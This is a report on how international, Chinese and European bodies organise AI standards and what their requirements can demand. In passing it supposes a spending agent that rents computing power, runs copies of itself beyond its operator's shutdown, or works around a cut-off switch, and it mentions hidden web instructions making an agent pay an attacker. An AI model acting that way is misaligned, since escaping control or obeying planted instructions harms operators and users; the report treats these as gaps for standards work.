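# Safety in AI standards: how Chinese, European and international bodies organise the work, and what their standards can require

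## What a technical standard is and what it can mean by safety

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out definitions, methods or requirements for shared use. Standards specify the proportions of A4 paper, the threads of screws and the tests a medical device must pass. Committees in Geneva, Brussels and Beijing are now writing standards for artificial intelligence, and lawmakers in Europe and China have given some of them a role in enforcing their AI rules.

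The usual definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies whose members represent countries. Part 2 of their Directives, which sets the rules for drafting, defines a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). Its stated purpose is to help international trade and communication. Safety is one of the listed aims a committee may choose, along with health, environmental protection, compatibility and limits on needless variety.

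A standard imposes no obligation by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can. A bank that buys an AI system, for example, can write a standard into the purchase contract. In the European Union, a company that follows certain standards is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that without a shared method, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor would have to judge evidence that differed from one provider to the next. World trade law also gives International Standards a special status. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, warned that judges and contract partners may expect a firm to have known and followed even the optional parts of a standard.

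Wide use is weak evidence that a standard works. Lane (2026) notes in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation or trust. Lane adds that governments can use standards to shut foreign products out of a market.

### Consensus

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which sets out the procedural rules for standards committees, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). Consensus therefore does not require unanimity. The process must also try to take every party's view into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

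The committee's leadership decides case by case who counts as an important part of the concerned interests, and how it handles an objection depends largely on that decision. Suppose one expert from a consumer group objects at every meeting that a draft lets AI systems spend too much money without approval. If the leadership finds that the expert does not represent an important part of the concerned interests, it records the objection in the minutes and moves on. If it finds that the expert does, it must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but the rules let the draft proceed even if the opposition continues. The losing side can appeal. A small group with a serious worry therefore has a right to be heard but little power to stop a text, while a large bloc of companies or countries can usually hold out for softer wording.

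### Five jobs a standard can do

*Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, sorts standards by purpose, and five of its types cover most of the work on AI. The invented sentences below show how much these types differ, using the example of an AI agent that can spend money, such as one that books business travel and pays with a company card.

| Job of the standard | What it might contain about the agent |
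|---|---|
| Fix terms | "Unauthorised payment: a payment that the agent completes outside the limits set by its user." |
| Make products work together | "The agent shall send each payment request in the following format, with its identifier and the user's authorisation." |
| Define a measurement | "Run the agent on the 10,000 tasks in Annex A and count the unauthorised payments." |
| Prescribe a management process | "The organisation shall name a person responsible for the agent's spending and shall review every unauthorised payment." |
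| Set a product requirement | "The agent shall complete no more than one unauthorised payment in the 10,000 tasks." |

The product requirement is useless without the definition and the measurement. The management process needs no test, so a company can name a responsible person before anyone has worked out how to count the agent's mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known management standard for AI, covers this kind of process. Agreed vocabulary also exists. OIML's *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the international body for legal metrology, lists a core standard that defines AI, bias, robustness and transparency. Measurement is less developed. Lane cites a NIST plan which found that relatively few projects in the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had focused on measurement, and that none dealt with measuring the effects of deployed systems on society.

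A committee short of measurements will tend to write process standards, but ISO/IEC tell drafters to state requirements as performance wherever possible. For a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, whereas a performance requirement describes the stability and strength tests that the table has to withstand. Standards should usually leave out the manufacturing process and specify tests of the final product. Exceptions include pressure vessels, whose manufacture has to be inspected. For most complex products, ISO/IEC prefer that the supplier provide a list of performance data, because exhaustive requirements are impractical, but they don't allow this for health and safety requirements. By that logic, a developer's published table of test scores could not replace a safety requirement.

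Performance requirements are hard to write for AI. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so two laboratories may get different results from one test. They propose to treat a result as reproducible when the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, even if the wording of the outputs differs. Thresholds are also hard to set, because a miss rate tolerated in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that general AI standards prescribe methods and evidence, and that sector standards set the thresholds. One unauthorised payment in 10,000 may be acceptable when an agent buys train tickets, but a hospital that lets an agent buy drugs would want a different figure.

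### Verbs and ranks

The verbs in a standard show which of its provisions are required. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still claim conformity. "May" gives permission. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law. If a draft says "the agent shall ask the user before it pays more than the limit", a seller whose agent never asks cannot claim conformity. If the draft said "should" instead, the same seller could. A press release might say that a standard "addresses" human oversight in either case, so that word doesn't show whether the standard requires it.

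The document's rank also matters. An ISO/IEC committee that cannot yet agree on an International Standard, or whose subject is still developing, can publish a Technical Specification. It can meet an urgent market need with a Publicly Available Specification, which expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. It can also publish a Technical Report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

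China labels its national standards documents with codes taken from the romanised Chinese: GB for a mandatory standard, GB/T for a recommended one and GB/Z for technical guidance. Under *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law, only national standards can be mandatory; industry and local standards are always recommendations. *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the measures on national standards from the market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, prohibits anyone from producing, selling, importing or providing a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard. The state only encourages the use of recommended standards, including in government procurement and basic public services.

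| Document | When a body uses it | Requirements inside? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The committee has reached consensus | Yes | Through law or contract |
| Technical Specification | Subject still developing, or support too weak for a full standard | Yes | Through law or contract |
| Publicly Available Specification | Urgent market need | Yes | Through law or contract |
| Technical Report | Surveys, data, state of the art | No, and no recommendations or permissions either | None |
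| GB | Health, life and property, national security, environment, basic needs of economic and social management | Yes | Binding |
| GB/T | Other matters that need uniform national requirements | Yes | Encouraged, or through law or contract |
| GB/Z | Technology still developing | Guidance, for reference | None by itself |

GB/Z documents, the lowest Chinese rank, have come to resemble their international counterparts. *国家标准化指导性技术文件管理规定* (2024), a consultation draft of the rules for these documents, divided them into specifications, which could later become national standards, and reports, which hold data, experience and trends. Under the draft, Chinese bodies could adopt a foreign technical specification as the first kind and a foreign technical report as the second. The revised rules took effect on 7 April 2025, according to *Revision “Administrative Provisions on National Standardization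 Guiding Technical Document” Published*, a notice from SESEC, the European standardisation expert posted to China. GB/Z documents are meant for technologies that are not mature enough for a national standard, which describes much of AI.

### The meanings of safety

People who work on AI standards use "safety" for at least seven different concerns, and the spending agent can fail on each of them.

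The oldest meaning of safety is protection from physical harm. For example, a patient could be hurt if an agent that restocks a hospital pharmacy orders the wrong strength of a drug. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping risk acceptable when a control system fails or behaves incorrectly. A functional safety engineer would ask whether payments stop or all go through when the software that enforces an agent's spending limit crashes. Security is protection against deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page that make the agent pay the attacker. All three have long histories outside AI, and AI committees can borrow from their established standards.

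ISO/IEC uses "trustworthiness" as an umbrella term for robustness, bias, transparency, safety and related properties. An agent can be transparent without being safe, for example if it keeps a clear record of its reckless purchases. The EU's AI Act protects fundamental rights alongside health and safety, and violating those rights causes a different kind of harm. If an agent that handles refunds pays customers with foreign names more slowly, the company is discriminating, even though nobody is injured and nothing has malfunctioned in the engineering sense.

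In China, safety also covers political content, so what the agent writes to a customer about Taiwan can be a safety matter. For many researchers who study the most capable models, AI safety mainly means preventing catastrophe caused by misuse or loss of human control. For example, someone might use the agent to buy materials for a biological weapon, or the agent might rent computing power with the company's money and run copies of itself that its operator cannot shut down.

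Evidence about one of these concerns is seldom evidence about another. An agent that withstands every known attack may still discriminate, and nobody can tell from an agent's flawless record on refunds what it would do with a rented data centre.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes the sorting harder because it covers both safety, as protection from accidents, and security, as protection from deliberate harm. China's industry ministry, MIIT, and three other agencies set out a plan for AI standards in the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). According to a note in the English edition, the translator chose between "safety", "security" and both at discretion. One branch of the standards system is labelled "Safety and governance" in one diagram and "Security and governance" in the next. Similarly, a committee with *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全,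 "AI anquan") in its title can appear in English as a committee on AI safety or on AI security, and both translations are correct. Chinese officials don't have to choose between the two meanings. The market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, uses *anquan* for life and property, for the nation and for the environment in a single sentence on when the state has to write a mandatory standard.

Outside observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the word *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in its English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the pledge as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies political language in China,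 disagrees, pointing to Chinese standards in force since November 2025 that list 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the pledge's signatories contributed to those standards. The two readings are compatible, since a company can worry about losing control of its models and also censor its chatbot. But Colville's evidence is a better guide to what a developer in China has to do, because it comes from requirements rather than a pledge.

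### When a requirement is meaningful

Whatever a committee means by safety, a requirement is meaningful if a developer could fail it, an outsider could check whether the developer meets it, and failing it has consequences.

The first two conditions are close to what ISO/IEC already expect of any sentence containing "shall". ISO and IEC define a requirement by objectively verifiable criteria and forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong", so their editors would reject "The agent shall be sufficiently safe". They would accept "The organisation shall have a policy on agent spending", and an auditor could check it in a minute, but a developer could fail it only by writing nothing down. How easily a careless developer would pass a requirement matters as much as whether it is possible in principle to fail it.

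The consequences of failing a standard have to come from outside the document, from a buyer who refuses the product or an authority that keeps it off the market. China's rules on political content carry such consequences. According to the China Media Project, a company must file its model with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model. These rules meet all three conditions, which measure how strongly a requirement binds and can be met whether or not its aim is good.

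A requirement that an agent never escape its operator's control would be hard to reconcile with the second condition. ISO and IEC bar drafters from specifying a product's stability or reliability unless a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time, and they do not accept a manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute.

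## International committees: ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE

ISO and IEC work together on information technology standards through a joint committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1. JTC 1 divides the work among subcommittees, and one of them, SC 42, has covered artificial intelligence since 2017. SC 42 is the closest thing to a world committee on AI standards, but none of its groups covers AI safety as a whole. A group on trustworthiness and a joint group on functional safety each do part of the work, and SC 42 leaves security largely to another subcommittee.

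### SC 42 and its groups

The American national body, ANSI, runs the SC 42 secretariat. Wael William Diab, also from the United States, has chaired the committee from the start and will until the end of 2027, according to ISO. SC 42's scope is to serve as the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's work on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. The scope mentions neither safety nor ethics, but the committee voted to add societal concerns to its programme at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. It could take up a new safety subject in the same way.

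Countries join SC 42 through their national standards bodies. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observing members mainly follow the work. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members and six published standards. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 attend each plenary, half of them online.

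SC 42 drafts standards in working groups (WG), which belong to it alone, and joint working groups (JWG), which it shares with another committee. Ad hoc groups (AHG) handle a particular task, such as relations with another committee. The table combines the working groups in the 2025 plan with the ad hoc groups in the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

| Group | Subject | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, such as terms and management systems | None |
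| WG 2 | Data | None |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | None |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | None |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches and characteristics | None |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | SC 7, software engineering |
| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | ISO/TC 215, health informatics |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | IEC SC 65A, industrial control systems |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | ISO/TC 37, language and terminology |
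| JWG 6 | Schemes for assessing conformity | ISO CASCO, conformity assessment |
| JWG 7 | AI in financial systems | ISO/TC 68, financial services |
| Joint advisory group | AI and sustainability | SC 39, sustainability and data centres |
| AHG 4 | Liaison on security | SC 27, information security and privacy |
| AHG 7 | Cooperation with Europe | CEN and CENELEC |

JWG 1, on the governance of AI in organisations, finished its standard and disbanded in 2022. SC 42 now has more joint groups than groups of its own. Its leaders present this as a success, since most AI ends up inside somebody else's product. Demand for the newest joint groups has come from certification and finance. In October 2024, SC 42 backed a joint group with CASCO, the ISO committee that writes rules for auditors and certifiers (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024), and the group on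 finance followed.

### Where the safety work goes

WG 3 has the widest safety remit. It drafts horizontal standards, meant for every sector, on the properties that ISO and IEC group under trustworthiness. This work covers the robustness of neural networks, unwanted bias and explainability, and includes TS 8200, a framework for keeping automated AI systems controllable. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) also lists a template for documenting ethical matters among the group's proposals. Potter, a member of ISO's committee on archives and records, followed SC 42's October 2025 plenary from outside. *Watching the Shift* (Potter, 2025) lists ISO/IEC 42105, a draft on human oversight, among three documents that other committees would have to take into account. A sector committee can use such a text and add what its own products need.

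Functional safety also began in WG 3. In April 2020, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records, SC 42 approved a project on three situations:

- An AI system performs a safety function itself. For example, a camera system stops a press when it sees a hand.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, such as a switch that cuts the power to a robot.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function that may contain no AI at all.

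SC 42 asked IEC SC 65A for comments in 2021. SC 65A maintains IEC 61508, the basic international standard on functional safety, so its engineers had the safety expertise to complement SC 42's knowledge of AI. The two committees then agreed to form JWG 4, which had held its first meeting by the October 2023 plenary, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024). The original project became a Technical Report, TR 5469. JWG 4 is now developing a Technical Specification on the same subject, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples.

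The timetable is slow. In its September 2025 plan, SC 42 expected to publish TS 22440 within three years and possibly turn it into a full International Standard after that. Other committees then have to adapt it to their own domains. JWG 3 had already planned a healthcare document based on TR 5469, reasoning that functional safety is by definition specific to a domain and its uses. For example, a hospital robot and a chemical plant need different safety functions, even if the same model runs both.

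According to a summary by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) of a 2026 resolution on joint groups by ISO's Technical Management Board, ISO pools the votes of all the parent committees and counts each country once. After national members vote on a complete draft at the enquiry stage, the chairs of the parent committees decide together how to proceed. Neither SC 42 nor SC 65A can therefore settle a jointly drafted functional safety text alone, and each country has to reconcile the views of its AI experts and control engineers before it votes.

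SC 42 has a looser arrangement for security. In October 2019 it set up an ad hoc group to work with SC 27, the information security committee, and it has renewed the group many times since. SC 42 describes the relationship as an "enhanced liaison". Each committee can read the other's documents, and SC 42 can send comments, but they have no joint working group to draft a common text. This is odd, because SC 42 has a joint group with the banking committee. One possible explanation, though it is a guess, is that SC 27 already has an established programme and little reason to share it.

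Some of the work happens outside SC 42. In February 2026 a list of new proposals from ISO (2026) included two documents titled "Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence", one on definitions and one on general requirements. Both belong to ISO/TC 22, the committee for road vehicles, which is sensible because car engineers know what a braking system has to do.

### Two cases that fit badly

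Loss of control is a harder case than braking, as when the spending agent rents computing power and runs copies of itself beyond its operator's reach. WG 3 can treat this as a problem of controllability or oversight, and it has the most relevant texts. JWG 4 can ask whether a cut-off switch works when someone needs it. But functional safety methods were developed for equipment that breaks or has design faults, not for equipment that tries to get around the switch. If an agent did that, its past failure rate would be poor evidence about its next attempt. SC 27 does deal with opponents who try to get around controls, but it usually works on protecting systems from people rather than operators from their own systems.

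All three committees could extend their methods to this case. A sensible project would probably combine the description of control from WG 3, the testing of protective functions from JWG 4 and the assumption of a clever opponent from SC 27. No group in the SC 42 structure is responsible for combining them.

Dangerous capabilities fit even less well. A model that gives a user workable advice on a biological weapon may be robust and transparent, and it may obey its operator in everything else. Nothing has malfunctioned, so functional safety standards barely apply. If the user simply asked for the advice, there was no attack for a security standard to stop. The best fit is WG 1's ISO/IEC 42005, which guides organisations in assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect people and society. A developer could record the weapons risk in such an assessment, but the standard is guidance,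 and the developer would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

SC 42's division of labour makes it hard to say which committee should make that last decision. SC 42 writes horizontal standards and expects sector committees to add the specifics, much as Bisconti and Galisai propose for thresholds. This works for a diagnostic tool, because health has a committee, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. Its developer releases it before anyone knows whether a bank, a school or a hospital will use it, and the weapons risk is present wherever it is used. A limit on dangerous capabilities would therefore have to come from a horizontal committee, which normally leaves limits to others.

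SC 42's leaders said in their 2024 plan that it was a challenge to find gaps in emerging areas that the existing programme and working groups did not cover. To find them, the committee relies partly on its members and partly on outside organisations in liaison with it. ISO lists 26 organisations in the highest liaison category, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and a society of film and television engineers. None of the 26 focuses mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

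### Generative AI, agents and testing

The committee has nevertheless begun to work on newer systems. Between late 2024 and September 2025 it added several projects, including ones on generative AI risks, AI incident reporting and resilience assessment. Incident reports could help with both of the cases above, since a committee that learns of a near miss can base a concrete requirement on it.

The most relevant project for safety testing came from Singapore. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed method for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour. The agency put the project before SC 42's plenary in Singapore in April 2026 and described it as the first international standard of its kind. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, describes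 it more modestly as an approved work item for a Technical Specification. JWG 2 had been discussing a document on red teaming for language models since at least 2024.

This project could do more about dangerous capabilities than anything else on SC 42's programme. Laboratories already test their models for such capabilities, and an agreed method would make the results easier to compare. But a method alone does not settle which capabilities testers must look for or what result should stop a release. For example, two developers could both follow the method even if one tested for insults and the other for help with nerve agents.

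Agents are further down the agenda. WG 1 has been revising the committee's basic vocabulary, and its October 2025 discussions included the meaning of "agentic AI", according to Potter. The other groups' yearly roadmaps, as of September 2025, mention agents and more advanced systems as follows.

| Group | Subject | When |
|---|---|---|
| WG 2, data | Data management for the context that agents use | Within 12 months |
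| WG 4, applications | Possible projects on human-machine teaming and AI agents | Within 36 months |
| WG 5, computation | "Potential AGI related topic" | After five years or more |

WG 5 mostly deals with efficiency and performance measurement, so even the entry on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, need not be about safety. The dates are a greater concern. In April 2021 SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on controllability, and it published the resulting standard, TS 8200, three years later. An AGI project that started in 2030 and moved at the same speed would produce its first text in 2033. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) likewise allowed 36 months to amend the terminology standard, with publication due in October 2026. However, a roadmap is only a forecast, and a member that wants a project sooner can propose one, as Singapore did.

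The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, has been working on other technologies. At its November 2025 plenary in Chengdu, it set up an ad hoc group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, and authorised a workshop on intelligent uncrewed systems (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). At the next plenary, in São Paulo in May 2026, it began a survey on future work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Its *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) reported better coordination, neuromorphic computing and metaverse systems as the themes. The survey could lead to a new group on advanced AI, but the group would need a sponsor.

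### WG 13 and its map

JTC 1 also has its own working group on trustworthiness, WG 13, which dates from 2019 and sits outside SC 42. It looks at how different committees' work on the subject fits together. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), it keeps an inventory of trustworthiness work across JTC 1, the rest of ISO and IEC, and other standards bodies, with a "heat map" showing how far each committee deals with trust and related ideas. WG 13 also defines common terms and concepts for the others to use.

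A map like this could show that no committee covers loss of control, but only if someone had put loss of control on the list of things to look for, because the heat map grew out of a request that committees report on terms such as "trust" and "trustworthiness" in their own fields. WG 13 also can't fill a gap it finds in AI. Its terms of reference exclude domain-specific trustworthiness standards, including any within the scope of a JTC 1 subcommittee, and AI belongs to SC 42.

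WG 13's work builds on a definition of trustworthiness proposed by the advisory group that preceded it: "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The word "verifiable" is valuable because it rules out mere promises. However, the definition does not establish whose expectations take priority when stakeholders disagree. For example, the buyer of an agent may expect it to finish the job at any hour without asking, while the public expects someone to be able to stop it.

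WG 13 has 124 registered members from 20 countries, and participation has grown. Its main text, ISO/IEC 31303, an overview of trustworthiness and its concepts, has reached the enquiry stage. But the convenor announced his resignation just before the September 2026 meeting, and the call for a successor will come only in spring 2027. The group is still aligning its terms after seven years, and at the September meeting it created a subgroup to look for gaps in vocabulary between its projects.

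### ITU and IEEE

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, and ITU-T is its standards arm. Its members are states, but companies and universities can also join and submit proposals. A company can submit a draft to ITU-T under its own name, as governments do, while in ISO and IEC it has to work through a national body, which forms one position for the whole country. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, is open to individuals. Engineers can join many of its working groups without a country's backing, although companies hold the votes in some IEEE projects. IEEE is therefore the easiest of these organisations for an independent safety researcher to join.

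In May 2026, ITU-T's Study Group 21 started a document on classifying AI agents and on requirements for their capability levels (ITU, *Executive summary*, 2026). Three of the six editors work at CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. A shared capability scale could be useful for safety because a regulator could attach stricter duties to the higher levels. However, ITU-T has registered the document as a Technical Report, not as a Recommendation, which is its term for a standard. A scale that shows buyers how much an agent can do also has a different purpose from a test of whether it can do something dangerous.

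ITU-T also works on security through its Study Group 17, which has a liaison with WG 13. ITU's July 2025 sessions on AI standards included a part on AI security, which opened with a keynote on agentic AI (ITU, 2025). Such sessions can produce proposals, but they do not set requirements.

IEEE's work is closer to engineering design. Its 7000 series, which grew out of a programme on ethics, includes IEEE 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems and IEEE 7009 on their fail-safe design. Fail-safe design is directly relevant to loss of control because it concerns what a system does when something goes wrong, but, like functional safety, it is limited if the system itself works against the safeguard. IEEE also publishes jointly with ISO and IEC. For example, the proposals ISO listed in July 2026 included a software-testing document under all three names, which SC 7 will develop (ISO, 2026).

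ITU and IEEE both have liaison status with SC 42. A liaison officer also passes reports on JTC 1's plenaries to ITU-T's advisory group, such as ITU's *Report of the ISO/IEC JTC 1 Plenary (November 2025)* (2026). These links help the organisations avoid duplicating standards, but don't oblige any of them to write a missing one.

### Who answers for the whole

No international body is responsible for AI safety as a whole. SC 42 comes closest, because its scope covers AI in general and it may advise every other ISO and IEC committee. But it can't compel the road vehicle committee or SC 27 to follow its advice, and it has no authority over ITU or IEEE. The management boards of ISO and IEC, which approved SC 42 in 2018, could create a safety committee. They oversee standards in fields as varied as lifts and dentistry, so they are more likely to respond to a proposal for such a committee than to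 propose it themselves.

The case for leaving safety work with existing committees is convincing for robots, cars and medical devices, where an established committee already feels responsible for the harm. The people who know about safety are experts in particular kinds of failure, and a central safety committee might attract generalists while the control engineers and security experts stayed where they were. JWG 4 exists because SC 42 went to those experts. The case is much weaker for loss of control and dangerous capabilities, which had no committee before AI and still have none. The quickest way to fill this gap would be for one of SC 42's participating members to propose a project, which would need enough support from the others to go ahead.

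## European committees: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI

In Europe, the European Commission can order a standards project on AI, so a committee doesn't have to wait for a member country to propose one. The EU recognises three standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). EU product laws state their essential requirements in broad terms, and the Commission asks one or more of these organisations to work out the technical detail. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, works under such an order. The order covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and does not mention general-purpose models.

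### How a law sets the agenda

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a catalogue entry by the distributor iTeh Standards, the committee's main task is to support EU law and policy, though it also serves the wider needs of Europe's economy and society. Its international counterpart, SC 42, is not tied to any legislature.

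Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not specify how the maker of a recruitment tool should measure accuracy or how much is enough. The Commission sends the European bodies a standardisation request covering such articles, and they can refuse it. If they accept, JTC 21 writes the drafts, national members comment and vote, and the Commission checks each standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards, the authorities then have to prove that the company does not comply.

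The request also limits what the committee can write. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), a standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. Each standard must have an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover and lists any relevant requirements left out. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering a legal requirement. Several EU officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors". They do not draft, but they can warn the committee early if a text would fail the Commission's check.

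Changes in EU law also change what the committees work on. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, obliges the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together. A maker of medical devices, for example, could then avoid doing the same tests twice. The regulation also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery law, which is to have its own AI requirements by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

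### The 2023 request and its replacement

The Commission issued its first AI request, known as M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC accepted it and had until April 2025 to deliver, but in September 2024 they reported significant delays. A year later, JTC 21's secretariat explained the delays in slides that became the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many experts had never drafted a standard.

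On 23 June 2025 the Commission adopted a second request, C(2025) 3871, which standards catalogues list as M/613. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes M/613 as an amendment to M/593, but the Commission's text repeals and replaces the 2023 decision. The difference matters little in practice because the new decision keeps the same scope and list of deliverables. The new decision also aligns the technical requirements with the final Act, sets a new deadline and requires CEN and CENELEC to report every three months.

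A published copy of the decision gives the new deadline as 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision was adopted, but the secretariat's slides give August 2026. The later date is almost certainly right, because the decision does not expire until 28 February 2027.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

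By then the Digital Omnibus had postponed some of the Act's duties, citing the late standards as one of the reasons. The duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Ten areas, four working groups

JTC 21 divides the drafting among WG 2 (operational aspects), WG 3 (engineering aspects), WG 4 (foundational and societal aspects) and WG 5 (cybersecurity). The table lists the ten areas in the Commission's request and the article of the Act that each supports. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

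| Area | Article | Main deliverable | Group | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | WG 2 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | Standards on datasets and bias | Probably WG 3 | In development, September 2025 |
| Record keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | WG 4 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | WG 4 | Draft |
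| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | WG 4 | Enquiry in Germany to October 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | WG 4 | German project opened August 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | WG 4 | German project opened August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Probably WG 5 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | WG 2 | In force, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework | Probably WG 2 | Project adopted by September 2024 |

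Three of the assignments are inferences. WG 3 had a data governance project in 2023, according to slides by DIN (2023), the German standards body. WG 2 wrote an earlier report on conformity assessment, listed in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*. WG 5 works only on cybersecurity. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

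WG 4 has five drafts, half of the list, and all are parts of a single "trustworthiness framework". Although the group works on societal aspects, it is also responsible for accuracy and robustness, which are engineering matters. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts by the EU-backed project StandICT.eu, invited specialists in those two subjects to join either WG 4 or WG 3.

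Those two parts also appear to be the furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the German project on accuracy to August 2026, a month after the quality management standard came out, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. This is roughly what one would expect in a field with few agreed measurements. Even the Commission was cautious, asking for standards that make providers choose, declare and validate their own accuracy measures, and for measures and levels specific to particular kinds of system only "where justified".

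The drafts depend on one another. A provider following the logging draft also needs the drafts on risk management and quality management, because the logging draft incorporates parts of both. For instance, if a dangerous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and its source. The provider must do the risk management first to know which situations those are.

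JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international standards, and its scope includes considering this. The Commission also prefers international standards, but only if they fit the Act. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, did not fit because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that in 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the European context.

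A company that uses an ordinary management standard asks what could stop it from reaching its own objectives. JTC 21's risk management draft instead requires it to ask what its system could do to other people, and expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. Similarly, the quality management draft in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* defines quality as meeting the Act's requirements. It leaves out the customer expectations that count as quality in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so a chatbot that pleases its users could still be of poor quality under the draft.

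### ETSI's security committee

ETSI has its own committee on securing artificial intelligence, TC SAI. It works on protecting AI from attackers, a subject that overlaps with WG 5's. In April 2024 its projects included a report on mitigation strategies and a technical specification on AI computing platforms, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal.

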